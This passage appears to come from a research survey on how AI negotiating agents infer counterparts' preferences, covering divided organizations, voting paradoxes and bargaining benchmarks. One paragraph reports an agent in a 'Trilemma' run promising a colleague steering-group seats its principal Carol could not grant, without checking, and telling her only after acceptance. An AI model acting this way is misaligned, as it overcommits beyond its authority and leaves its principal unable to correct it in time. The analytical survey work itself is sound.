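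This skill hardly transferred between tasks. The study's other two tasks were decoding circuits and guessing words, and a model trained on two of the three did poorly on the third. Qiu and colleagues may have seen their training carry over because booking hotels and booking flights are much more alike than these tasks are. Bargaining over equipment is less like either kind of booking than they are like each other.

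The simulated users in all three studies were also sincere. They picked the flight or film they liked best, and gained nothing by misleading the assistant. The supplier's agent may concede on price just for show, which is why the opening example counts each offer as only 3-to-1 evidence. A model that learned from sincere users might treat each offer as 9-to-1 evidence. After three offers it would be over 99% sure that delivery comes first, when it should be only 87% sure.

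## When the principal is an organization

So far, we have assumed that the supplier has a single set of priority weights. In a real company, each department has its own, and they may not combine into one. Suppose the supplier's agent concedes on delivery for three rounds and then takes the concession back, perhaps because the operations department saw the draft contract for the first time that morning. The clinic's agent might instead decide that its estimate of the supplier's priorities was wrong, or that the earlier offers were a trick.

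### Three departments and three drafts

Suppose the supplier is choosing among three draft contracts. Finance wants a high price, operations wants a late delivery date, and legal wants as little liability as possible if the equipment fails. Each department judges the drafts only by its own concern.

| Draft | Price | Delivery | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | early | capped |
| B | medium | late | unlimited |
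| C | low | in between | none |

Finance therefore ranks the drafts A, B, C, operations ranks them B, C, A, and legal ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on two drafts at a time:

- A beats B, because finance and legal prefer it.
- B beats C, because finance and operations prefer it.
- C beats A, because operations and legal prefer it.

Whichever draft the supplier chooses, two of the three departments would prefer the same alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each department ranks the drafts consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

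The order of the votes then decides the result, so whoever sets the order can pick the contract. If the departments first compare A with B and then compare the winner with C, they choose C. If they start with B and C, they choose A, and if they start with C and A, they choose B.

No set of priority weights could reproduce these votes. Weights give each draft a total score, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. An agent that assumed the organization had a single mind would have to attribute one of the votes to error or bluffing.

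Cycles may not be common. Three departments can rank three drafts in 216 ways (6 × 6 × 6), and only 12 of these produce a cycle, so random rankings would produce one about 6% of the time. If every department cared only about price and preferred the draft closest to its own ideal figure, no cycle could occur, because the favorite of the department with the middle figure would win a majority vote against every other draft. Cycles can arise more easily when a contract covers several issues.

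### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't imply

Perhaps a better voting procedure would reveal what the supplier wants. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what any procedure can do. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning the members' rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever the members' rankings are.
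- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the members order those two.
- No member's preferences automatically become the group's.

Voting on pairs breaks the first condition, as the three drafts show. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second breaks the third condition, and here it also leaves the drafts tied at three points each. Letting the chief executive decide everything breaks the last condition, though many companies would see nothing wrong with that.

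Arrow's theorem implies that there is no neutral way to infer the supplier's wishes from its departments' rankings. In general, the clinic's agent also needs to know how the supplier makes decisions. The theorem doesn't imply that companies can't make decisions, or that this supplier's departments are in a cycle. It also applies only to rankings. If finance could show that draft A would bring in $50,000 more than C, and operations that C would save $5,000 in overtime, the supplier could compare these amounts without contradicting Arrow.

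### The case for treating a company as one agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, governments and universities can themselves be agents. On their view, something is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to explain and predict its behavior. A group's attitudes still depend on those of its members, so the view doesn't require a mysterious group mind.

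Their case rests partly on a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three managers at the supplier agree that the company should promise early delivery only if it has enough trucks and the clinic will pay full price.

| Manager | Enough trucks? | Full price? | Promise early delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | yes | yes | yes |
| Operations | no | yes | no |
| Legal | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

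A majority of the supplier's three managers accepts each of the two reasons for promising early delivery, but two of the three reject the promise itself. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group with purposes is bound to resolve such conflicts by requiring consistency of the group as a whole, not of each member separately. The supplier could do this by voting on the two reasons and accepting whatever follows from them, in which case it would promise early delivery. An agent would predict this correctly if it treated the supplier as a single reasoner, but not if it polled the managers on the promise.

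But if the legal manager knows that the two reasons will decide the matter, she can block the promise by voting that there aren't enough trucks, whatever she believes. To predict that vote, the clinic's agent has to consider individual managers after all. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and concludes that it bears on how to design institutions, not on whether groups have minds.

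The clinic's agent doesn't need to answer that question. A single set of weights will describe the supplier's preferences well if the supplier has a fixed price list, a written delivery policy and one director who signs everything, because its answers will then vary little from week to week. The weights will be a poor guide if the supplier's answer depends on which department reads the draft last.

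### The case for looking inside

In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie treat bargaining within each side as one of four basic processes in a negotiation, along with dividing value, creating it, and shaping the relationship between the sides. *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015) quotes Walton and McKersie's observation that organizations "usually lack internal consensus about the objectives they will attempt to obtain". Walton and McKersie add that parts of an organization may disagree about its priorities and about the least it should accept. These correspond to the priority weights and the reservation value, the main quantities a partner model is meant to estimate.

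Political scientists have studied the same problem in diplomacy. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement at one level, and each side's constituents decide at the other whether to ratify it, either in a formal vote or by choosing whether to cooperate with it. The constituents can't amend the agreement without reopening the talks. Putnam calls the set of agreements that one side's constituents would approve its win-set.

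A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets (the agreements each side's constituents would accept) overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a negotiator whose constituents would accept almost anything is also easier to press for concessions, so negotiators have a reason to exaggerate how much opposition they face from constituents, much as an agent may falsely claim limited authority.

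Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a party breaks its promise because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, the negotiator means to keep the promise but can't get it ratified. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, especially since a negotiator can disguise one as the other.

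Language-model agents can cause an involuntary defection by promising something their principal may be unable to deliver. In one run of *Trilemma*, the agent of an employee called Carol offered a colleague seats in the company's steering group sessions, though Carol wasn't a member of the group. Her agent questioned in its private reasoning whether the offer was possible but didn't check. By the time it told Carol she could "ratify or claw back" the offer, the colleague's agent had accepted.

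### How an agent could misread a divided supplier

The clinic's agent may mistake one department's priorities for those of the whole supplier. Suppose the supplier's operations manager writes the brief, insists on late delivery and barely mentions price. The clinic's agent reads the resulting messages correctly and offers late delivery and training in May in return for a low price. By the weights of the supplier as a whole, that deal is worth only 40 points to the supplier, the least it would accept, and 50 to the clinic. The best deal would have given the supplier 90 and the clinic 70. The clinic's agent also can't assume that the same department handles a given subject at every company. Lipsky and colleagues describe a survey of 51 corporations in which the legal department managed policies on resolving disputes at 26, human resources at 13, and a separate office or ombudsman at 12.

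A shift of power inside the supplier can also look like bad faith. Lipsky and colleagues studied an American federal agency whose deputy counsel had introduced progressive policies for settling disputes out of court. Some managers thought these policies were a way of second-guessing their decisions. The deputy counsel left after a turf battle, and the agency's commitment weakened. Someone she had promised mediation could easily have felt deceived, even though she had meant what she said. If the clinic's agent mistakes such a shift for bad faith, it may retaliate by withdrawing its own concessions. It would do better to ask who now has to approve the contract.

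An agent that assumes an organization has a single view may also miss a deal that both sides would ratify. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, and both objected that prudent countries shouldn't have to bail out spendthrifts. But officials in the German chancellor's office and economics ministry privately wanted a stimulus and had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry and the central bank on their own. An observer who took the objections as the settled position of both countries would have expected no deal. In Washington, some officials who wanted a tougher energy policy invited foreign negotiators to put more pressure on the US government.

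At the summit, Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan to new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States to end price controls on domestic oil. Putnam argues that the agreement was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already favored what the other countries were demanding. He acknowledges that it is harder to establish what the governments would have done without the summit.

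Averaging the departments' wishes can produce a position that no department holds. Suppose finance gives price a weight of 90 and delivery a weight of 10, operations does the reverse, and neither will approve an offer it scores below 60 points.

| Offer | Finance | Operations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's price, clinic's delivery date | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Clinic's price, supplier's delivery date | 10 | 90 | 50 |
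| Both halfway | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of the three offers, only the halfway one fails no matter which department has the final say. An agent that works from the average sees all three as equally good, and probably sees the halfway one as the safest.

### Negotiation games with many parties

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model notices when the organization behind a counterpart agent is divided. Researchers usually treat each organization as undivided. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, counts a team or organization as a single principal. In one scenario from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, each agent represents a nation and is scored only by a points total. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, drew some of their games from position papers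 written for a climate negotiation exercise, but they still gave each player one number per goal. They also let every player see everyone's numbers, and used algorithms instead of language models as players.

Games with several openly competing parties come somewhat closer. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six agents negotiated over a project such as an airport. They represented bodies such as the company proposing the project, its funder and an environmental group, and each had a secret score sheet. A deal had to satisfy at least five of the six, including the proposer and the funder. Before the talks began, GPT-4 correctly guessed 61% of the other parties' preferred options, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had only its own instructions and common sense about what such bodies usually want. Of its games, 81% ended in a valid deal,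 but only 33% ended in a deal acceptable to all six.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the study with other models. Two DeepSeek reasoning models reached valid deals in 90% and 95% of games and satisfied all six parties in 65% and 55%. But results varied widely between games. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of the original games and in none of another set, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 85% and 80%. A model's score in one such game is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle different parties, let alone a company's departments.

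*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) offers related evidence on mistaken suspicion. Five agents negotiated 20 projects in turn, each needing four votes, while one agent secretly tried to prevent any deal. After each project, the agents rated how much they trusted one another. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated trust with a fixed rubric, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from parties it distrusted were on the saboteur's proposals. Most were on proposals from honest parties that bargained hard. The main models did better with the other rating methods, and 69% to 100% of such votes were on the saboteur's proposals. One of those methods counted an unexplained reversal of an endorsement as evidence against a party, so it would lower trust in a supplier whose legal department overruled its sales department.

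The agents also missed deals that would have passed. Every project had a package that met all four honest parties' minimums, and those four could have approved it without the saboteur. Yet when the agents had trust scores but no advice on using them, 47% to 64.5% of the negotiations ended without a deal. One agent rejected a proposal because it expected two others, including the City, to reject it anyway. The City voted yes, but the proposal failed.

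In all these games, each party has an agent that argues for it openly. The clinic's agent, however, hears from only one agent, the supplier's, and has to infer that this agent represents several parties.

### Do models flatten groups?

An agent that can't consult the departments has to guess their views, and models tend to portray groups as too uniform. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared people's answers with those of models posing as members of various demographic groups. The models' answers were less diverse for every group and type of question. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) attributes some of this uniformity to fine-tuning for alignment and calls the result "consensus collapse". According to the review *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), researchers still lack a standard benchmark for variety within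 groups.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models exaggerate the differences between groups, which is compatible with this finding because they also understate the differences within groups. In an American survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, so about 90% is among people who share the same politics. In the models' simulated answers, political views appear to explain 60% to 69%, leaving only 31% to 40% within groups. A model that treated departments this way would portray the finance department as caring only about price, and would overlook a finance director who privately wants early delivery.

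Having models play the departments and talk to each other may not help. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), agents in three roles rated the importance of criteria in a healthcare decision. At first, all 12 measures of the difference between roles were clearly positive. After the agents exchanged numerical ratings, three were still clearly positive and six had reversed, although the role descriptions hadn't changed. The agents had lost track of which priorities belonged to which role. They hadn't simply converged, because overall disagreement didn't always shrink.

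These studies concern survey answers and role-play, so they show only that the clinic's agent might treat the people at the supplier as more alike than they are. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns of a similar problem on the agent's own side, where an agent serving several users may merge them into one principal or favor whoever writes most assertively.

Researchers could test this directly by reusing Li and colleagues' method of freezing the transcripts. In one version, the reader model would be told that a single director approves the supplier's contracts, and in another that finance, operations and legal vote on them. The model would then predict which of several packages the supplier would approve. If its answers were the same in both versions, even for packages on which the director and the majority disagreed, it would be treating the supplier as a single decision-maker.

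## Whether knowing the other side's preferences leads to better deals

An agent that avoids every mistake described so far can still waste what it knows about the other side. Suppose the clinic's agent knows that the supplier cares most about price, and the latest offer puts price and delivery halfway and training in May, which is worth 60 points to the clinic and 65 to the supplier. If the agent offers full price in return for early delivery, the clinic gets 70 points and the supplier 90. If it offers full price and asks for nothing, the clinic drops to 45 and the supplier gets 95, even though the agent is using the same correct partner model.

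To negotiate well, an agent has to form a correct model of the other side, use it to choose offers, and still be ahead after several replies. A poor deal doesn't show which of these the agent failed to do. One way to find out is to tell the agent what the other side wants and see whether its deals improve.

### A car sale with the answers supplied

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Romain Cosentino and three colleagues at Salesforce had two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, model, interior and warranty, and the weight each side gave each term changed at random from one negotiation to the next. In some conditions, the researchers gave an agent a prompt that listed the other side's preferences as critical, important or flexible. In the same prompt, they advised the agent always to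 demand something in return for whatever the other side needed.

The researchers gave this list to neither side, one side or both, and ran 100 negotiations per condition. They scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract).

| Who had the list | Buyer | Seller | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
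| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling only the seller the other side's preferences raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is over three times its standard error and probably real, but the seller's loss is about 1.7 times its standard error and could be chance. With a second model, DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and lowered the seller's by 0.016. Informing only the buyer had small effects with both models, and with DeepSeek-R1 the buyer's own score fell slightly.

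These averages appear to leave out negotiations that ended without a deal. If each of those counts as 0 for both sides, the Qwen buyer averages about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, while the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when it is informed. The additional failures to reach a deal may be due to chance, since informing DeepSeek-R1's seller didn't make failures more common.

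Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the agents had overlooked the list. They used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. By the middle of a negotiation, the accuracy of informed buyers' beliefs exceeded roughly 0.7, well above that of uninformed buyers. One informed buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. Informed buyers had been given the seller's preferences, so this is little evidence of their ability to infer preferences, but they probably hadn't overlooked the list.

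The sellers lost out by conceding terms for little in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior received almost the same price as sellers who got their choice, within $1,000 on average.

### Measuring what an agent gets for a concession

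To see how this happened, the researchers compared each offer an agent made with its previous one. They used two measures:

- concession = the sum of max(0, *d* × Δ) over the terms the agent mentions when reasoning about the other side
- own gain = the average of *s* × Δ over the agent's own most important terms

Here Δ is the change in the agent's offer on a term, typically on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of *d* is 1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of something and −1 if it believes the other side wants less. The value of *s* is defined the same way for the agent's own preference. A good trader's concession and own gain should both be positive.

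The table applies these measures to the clinic's two possible offers, counting price and delivery as its most important terms.

| New offer | Concession | Own gain | Change in the clinic's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, nothing in return | 0.5 | −0.25 | −15 |
| Full price for early delivery | 0.5 | 0 | +10 |

In the car sale, own gain was typically near zero or negative when agents made concessions. These scores are weak evidence of bad trading, because the measure counts half a step on price and half a step on delivery equally, so even the clinic's excellent trade scores zero. An agent that opens by asking for everything it wants also can't score above zero on its next offer. The comparison between conditions is better evidence. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least for its concessions.

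Sellers also tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen's buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1's buyers were more accommodating, so a buyer's firmness may depend on the model.

### The pull of the opening price

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price depended strongly on the first price anyone mentioned and only weakly on how much each side cared about price. If the agents had used what they knew about each other's preferences, how much each side cared should have mattered more. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when models bargained with copies of themselves over a single item. The correlation between the opening and final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

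A correlation like this can arise without anchoring. High costs might lead a seller both to open high and to settle high. In the supply-contract negotiations run by Liang and Xu, the quantity in a buyer's opening offer correlated at 0.91 with the final quantity, largely because buyers who expected to sell more also asked for more. But anchoring is a more plausible explanation in the other two experiments. If the opening price in the car sale had merely reflected the sides' price weights, those weights should have predicted the final price too. The sellers that Ríos and colleagues studied often opened at the same round figures, such as 50, despite having different costs.

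Experiments that change how the negotiation opens are more convincing. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer named the first price than when the seller did. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) compared ordinary price negotiations with ones in which the seller used an anchor. The anchor raised the agreed price, yet the GPT-4o buyers reported being more satisfied in 32 of 50 cases examined closely. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 as the buyer lowered the price in 35 of 50 cases. In one case, the opening price for an apartment was $2,850, and GPT-4o settled at $2,400 while o1 held out for $1,950. Both models are old, and newer ones may resist anchoring better than o1 did.

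Opening first isn't always an advantage. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did.

### A template for trading

Cosentino and colleagues tested whether the agents in the car sale could trade well if reminded to. Both agents had to fill in a template before every offer, naming one thing to concede and one thing to demand, then combining them into a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". Each condition again had 100 negotiations.

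| | Buyer | Seller | Distance from the Pareto frontier | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lists, no template | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 | 5% |
| No lists, template | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both lists, no template | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both lists, template | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 | 20% |

The template brought deals no closer to the frontier. Among informed agents, failures rose from 13 to 20 with the template, so it may also have prevented some deals, but the increase could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear improvement either.

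In one exchange that suggests why, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller's next offer included accessories but cut the allowance, the buyer's main request, back to $5,000. Each package made sense by itself, but the template made the agents plan a trade for the current turn without requiring them to build on the one already proposed.

Giving both sides the lists of each other's preferences reduced the distance from the frontier by about a third with both models. So agents that know each other's preferences reach somewhat more efficient deals, even though the side with more information doesn't reliably benefit from it.

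### Deals between agents that have to guess

In practice, agents rarely get a list of the other side's preferences. The agents studied by Li and colleagues had only the conversation to infer them from. They almost always reached agreement but left 20.5% of the attainable joint value unclaimed.

A random choice among the packages acceptable to both sides would have lost 24.1% of the joint value. Compared scenario by scenario, the negotiations recovered only 3.7 percentage points more than random choice (95% interval 2.4 to 5.1), or about 6 points on the clinic and supplier's 160-point scale. On the compatible issue, random choice would have found the best outcome 24.8% of the time, and the agents did no better. Dishonesty explains little of the shortfall. Agents lost 19.5% when instructed to be truthful and 21.6% when free to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

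Li and colleagues then split the deals according to how accurately their reader model had identified the two sides' preferences. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of joint value and the less accurate half 21.3%. The more accurate half got the compatible issue right 26.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the less accurate half. With only 154 deals, even a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

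This weak link is hard to interpret. The reader judged accuracy from finished transcripts, so a frank conversation could have made the preferences easier to read and the deal easier to find, even if neither agent understood the other especially well. The reader was also often wrong, so the more accurate half probably still contained many poor estimates of the partner's preferences. Comparing poor estimates with slightly better ones can't show how much a good one would help. Li and colleagues propose varying how much agents learn about each other before they negotiate. The car-sale experiment did this in a different setting, and its results suggest that good information helps the pair but doesn't get them all the way to the frontier.

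### Failing to act on a belief

In a negotiation, it is hard to tell whether an offer was a mistake, because its value depends on the reply. The A-or-B game that Sobotka and colleagues used avoids this problem, because the opponent has fixed habits and the payoffs are in the prompt. Once the model has an estimate of how often the opponent plays A, it can find its own best action with one comparison of expected payoffs.

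The researchers used probes to decode that estimate from each model's internal activity, then calculated what the best action based on it would have earned. In about 95% of games, that was more than the model actually earned. This figure includes even tiny improvements, but the losses were substantial. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on its decoded estimate would have secured almost all the rest. Part of the problem was a habit of choosing whichever action was labeled "A". Adding the decoded estimate to the prompt reduced this habit but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

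A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, almost closed the gap in games with two actions. Acting on its stated beliefs would have improved its results in only 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three actions. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment chose from 3,125 packages, so they may have had much more trouble, though nobody has measured this gap there.

A model can also act well without an accurate belief. Llama chose the best action 94% of the time in the version where probes were least accurate at identifying the opponent's type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves.

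Zhang and colleagues ran a similar analysis for agents bargaining over a price with a program. They compared an agent's usual earnings with its earnings when it received the correct Bayesian estimate of the program's price limit, urgency and stance, and with its earnings when it knew the true values. They also calculated a near-optimal strategy against the program. The table divides the gap between an agent's usual earnings and that strategy's earnings into three parts.

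| Model | Closed by the correct estimate | Closed by then learning the truth | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

GPT-4o-mini could hardly use the other side's true preferences even when it knew them. Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from a better estimate of those preferences, but when it knew the true values, it earned more than the reference strategy, which was only an approximation. Opus 4.7's main difficulty was therefore deciding what to do while still uncertain.

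These results may differ from the car sale, where true information did the informed side little good, partly because a single price limit is much easier to use than a ranked list of preferences. A buyer who knows the seller's limit can offer slightly more than it, whereas a buyer with a list still has to work out a package. The programmed seller also followed fixed rules, so an advantage over it may not carry over to another agent. In the grocery negotiations between language models described earlier, agents that knew the other side's limit got the smaller share.

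### A supply contract with a theoretical benchmark

Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiment also tests whether agents can exploit what they know. A buyer and a seller negotiated the order quantity and total payment. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, while the seller considered both equally likely. Both knew everything else, including how patient the other was. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy and both revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule where it applies.

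In the main experiment, where each model bargained with itself, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) but captured more of the surplus (98.9% against 91.0%). With the discounting in the prompts, the agents captured 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% in equilibrium. Real agents can exchange several offers in a minute, so the delay may matter less in practice.

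The agents only partly used a bargaining advantage that both sides knew about. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer should have received about 13% of the surplus but got 40.2%. When the buyer was much more patient, it should have received about 91% but got 70.9%. All nine models split the surplus more evenly than they should have.

Some weaker models agreed to contracts that lost them money, although the prompt told them to reject any such contract. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, almost never with the mid-range models, and never with the strongest. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that didn't reason before answering. This mistake is unrelated to misjudging the other side, because the agent had the information it needed to calculate its own profit.

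The 95.4% is also much higher than the 79.5% of joint value that Li and colleagues' agents captured, in large part because the tasks differ. In the supply contract, the total surplus depends only on the quantity, and the best quantity is the demand the buyer expects. The payment only divides the surplus. In Li and colleagues' five-issue negotiation, the agents have to discover which issues to trade, and neither can work that out from its own brief.

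### Why the studies seem to disagree

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents can model the other side's preferences. Li and colleagues find that agents' models of their partners are weak, but the two groups measured different things.

| | *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent knew about the other side | In some conditions, a ranked list of its preferences | Only the conversation |
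| Where the estimate came from | The negotiating agent's own reasoning | A reader model given the finished transcript |
| What counted as correct | Naming one of the five most important features, with the right direction | Naming the top priority among five issues |
| Models | Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 | Two unnamed families as negotiators, one model as reader |

The accuracy of about 0.7 in the car sale is not comparable to the 51.2% in Li and colleagues' experiment. In the car sale, an agent got credit for writing "the seller wants a higher price", which anyone could guess, whenever price was among the seller's five most important features. The same remark wouldn't have helped Li and colleagues' reader decide whether price mattered more than delivery.

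The uninformed agents in the car sale are the closest match to Li and colleagues' agents, and the two studies agree about them. The uninformed car-sale agents did better than chance but much worse than the informed ones. Agents without a list of the other side's preferences have trouble learning them, partly because they project their own preferences onto the other side and update slowly. Agents with a list have trouble profiting from it. An agent that has to infer preferences from messages probably has both problems, so fixing only one may do little to improve its deals.

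All the evidence on multi-issue bargaining by agents that know the other side's preferences comes from two open models released in 2025. The price bargaining results suggest that newer models can make good use of a simple fact about the other side. To test whether they can also use such knowledge to make trades between issues, researchers could tell a current model how much the supplier actually values each issue in a task like the clinic's, with another model bargaining for the supplier.

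### Accommodating the other side

When the sellers in the car sale were informed, the buyer gained more than the seller lost. A seller who valued the buyer's gains at least two-thirds as much as its own would have approved of that result. A company negotiating with its own subsidiary might care that much about the other side's gains, and so might a supplier hoping for years of repeat business, but most principals would not.

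Even the combined benefit to both sides is doubtful. Informing only the seller raised the sum of the two scores from 1.096 to 1.120, but if failed negotiations count as 0, the sum falls from about 0.95 to 0.87. The total can, however, rise without either side losing. When both of DeepSeek-R1's agents had lists, the buyer's score rose by 0.041 and the seller's by 0.029. In the clinic's case, agreeing to full price and getting nothing in return raises joint value from 125 to 140 points, but the clinic loses 15. Agreeing to full price in exchange for early delivery raises joint value to 160, and the clinic gains 10.

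Whether an accommodating agent has failed depends on what its principal asked for. The informed sellers were told to maximize their own result and give the buyer just enough to accept, so they failed by that standard. But they were also told that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having, which may have encouraged them to give way. The researchers could repeat the experiment with one group of sellers told to maximize their own score and another told to maximize the sum. If both groups gave away the same things, the generosity would be a habit of the model rather than a response to what the principals wanted.

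## What theory-of-mind benchmarks predict about negotiation

A clinic choosing between two AI agents might compare their scores on a theory-of-mind benchmark. Whether it should depends on the benchmark's construct validity and predictive validity, two properties that psychologists look for in any test. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, which here is partner modeling, or working out what the other side's principal wants, knows and believes. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast results outside the test, which here means how good a deal the agent gets for its principal.

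A test can predict deals without measuring partner modeling. An arithmetic test, for example, might predict them fairly well because agents have to add up points. Even a perfect measure of partner modeling might predict deals badly, because agents that know what the other side wants often fail to use that knowledge in their offers.

### The evidence each would need

Researchers can check construct validity by changing one thing at a time. The agent's answers should change when the supplier's priorities change, but not when only the tone of the messages or the agent's own payoff table changes. Models should also rank in roughly the same order on different questions that require the same inference.

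To check predictive validity, they need test scores and negotiation results for the same models. A simple correlation between the two would not be enough, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.8 with test scores and at 0.8 with deal results. Scores and results will then correlate at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) even if partner modeling contributes nothing of its own. A partial correlation removes this effect. With T for test scores, D for deal results, G for general capability and *r* for the correlation between two of them, it is:

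(*r*(T,D) − *r*(T,G) × *r*(D,G)) / √((1 − *r*(T,G)²) × (1 − *r*(D,G)²))

If scores and results correlated at 0.70 in this example, which sounds impressive, the partial correlation would be only 0.06 / 0.36, or 0.17.

### Five tests

Some benchmarks resemble the clinic's situation much more closely than others. In *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), models answer questions about recorded conversations. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025), they play a word game. TERMS-Bench (Zhang and colleagues) has them bargain over a price with a program, and PieArena (Zhu and colleagues) gives them cases from business-school courses. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent bargains for a simulated user.

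| Test | What the model sees | What it must produce | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegotiationToM | A conversation between two people | Each person's priorities, beliefs and intentions | Human annotators' labels |
| Decrypto | Hints, past codes and, in two of the three roles, secret keywords | Hints, guesses and predictions of others' guesses | The real code, or the other player's real guess |
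| TERMS-Bench | A program's offers and messages | Offers, plus an estimate of the program's limit, urgency and stance | Share of the surplus, and distance from the true values |
| PieArena | A case and a private brief | A contract | Points for each side |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | A user's instructions and private facts, and the other side's offers | A deal or a decision to walk away | The right outcome with no breach of duty |

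PieArena and SovereignNegotiation-Bench score results and conduct but not beliefs, so a good score on either doesn't show that the agent understood the other side.

### Questions about recorded conversations

Chan and colleagues used conversations in which two people, playing campsite neighbors, divided packages of food, water and firewood. After each round, a model had to say how each person ranked the three items, how each thought the other ranked them, and what each intended by a particular message. The 2024 models did significantly worse than people.

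The scoring makes better results hard to interpret. Each participant received a fixed ranking of the items before the talks, but annotators based the correct answer on what the participant had expressed so far. In one conversation, a participant says "I really need food too", and the correct answer is that this person wants food most. A round later, the same person asks for all the firewood and only one package of food, and the correct answer changes to firewood. If a participant bluffed about needing food, a model would earn a point for believing it.

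The belief questions have a shortcut like the one with the cake. In that same conversation, the question of what A thinks B wants always has the same correct answer as the question of what B wants, so a model could get both right without inferring anything about A's beliefs.

### Games with hidden information

In Decrypto, one player gives a partner hints about a secret code while an eavesdropper listens. Both partners know four keywords, while the eavesdropper has only the earlier hints and codes to help interpret a new hint. A good hint is clear to the partner but obscure to the eavesdropper, so the hint-giver has to consider what each of them knows.

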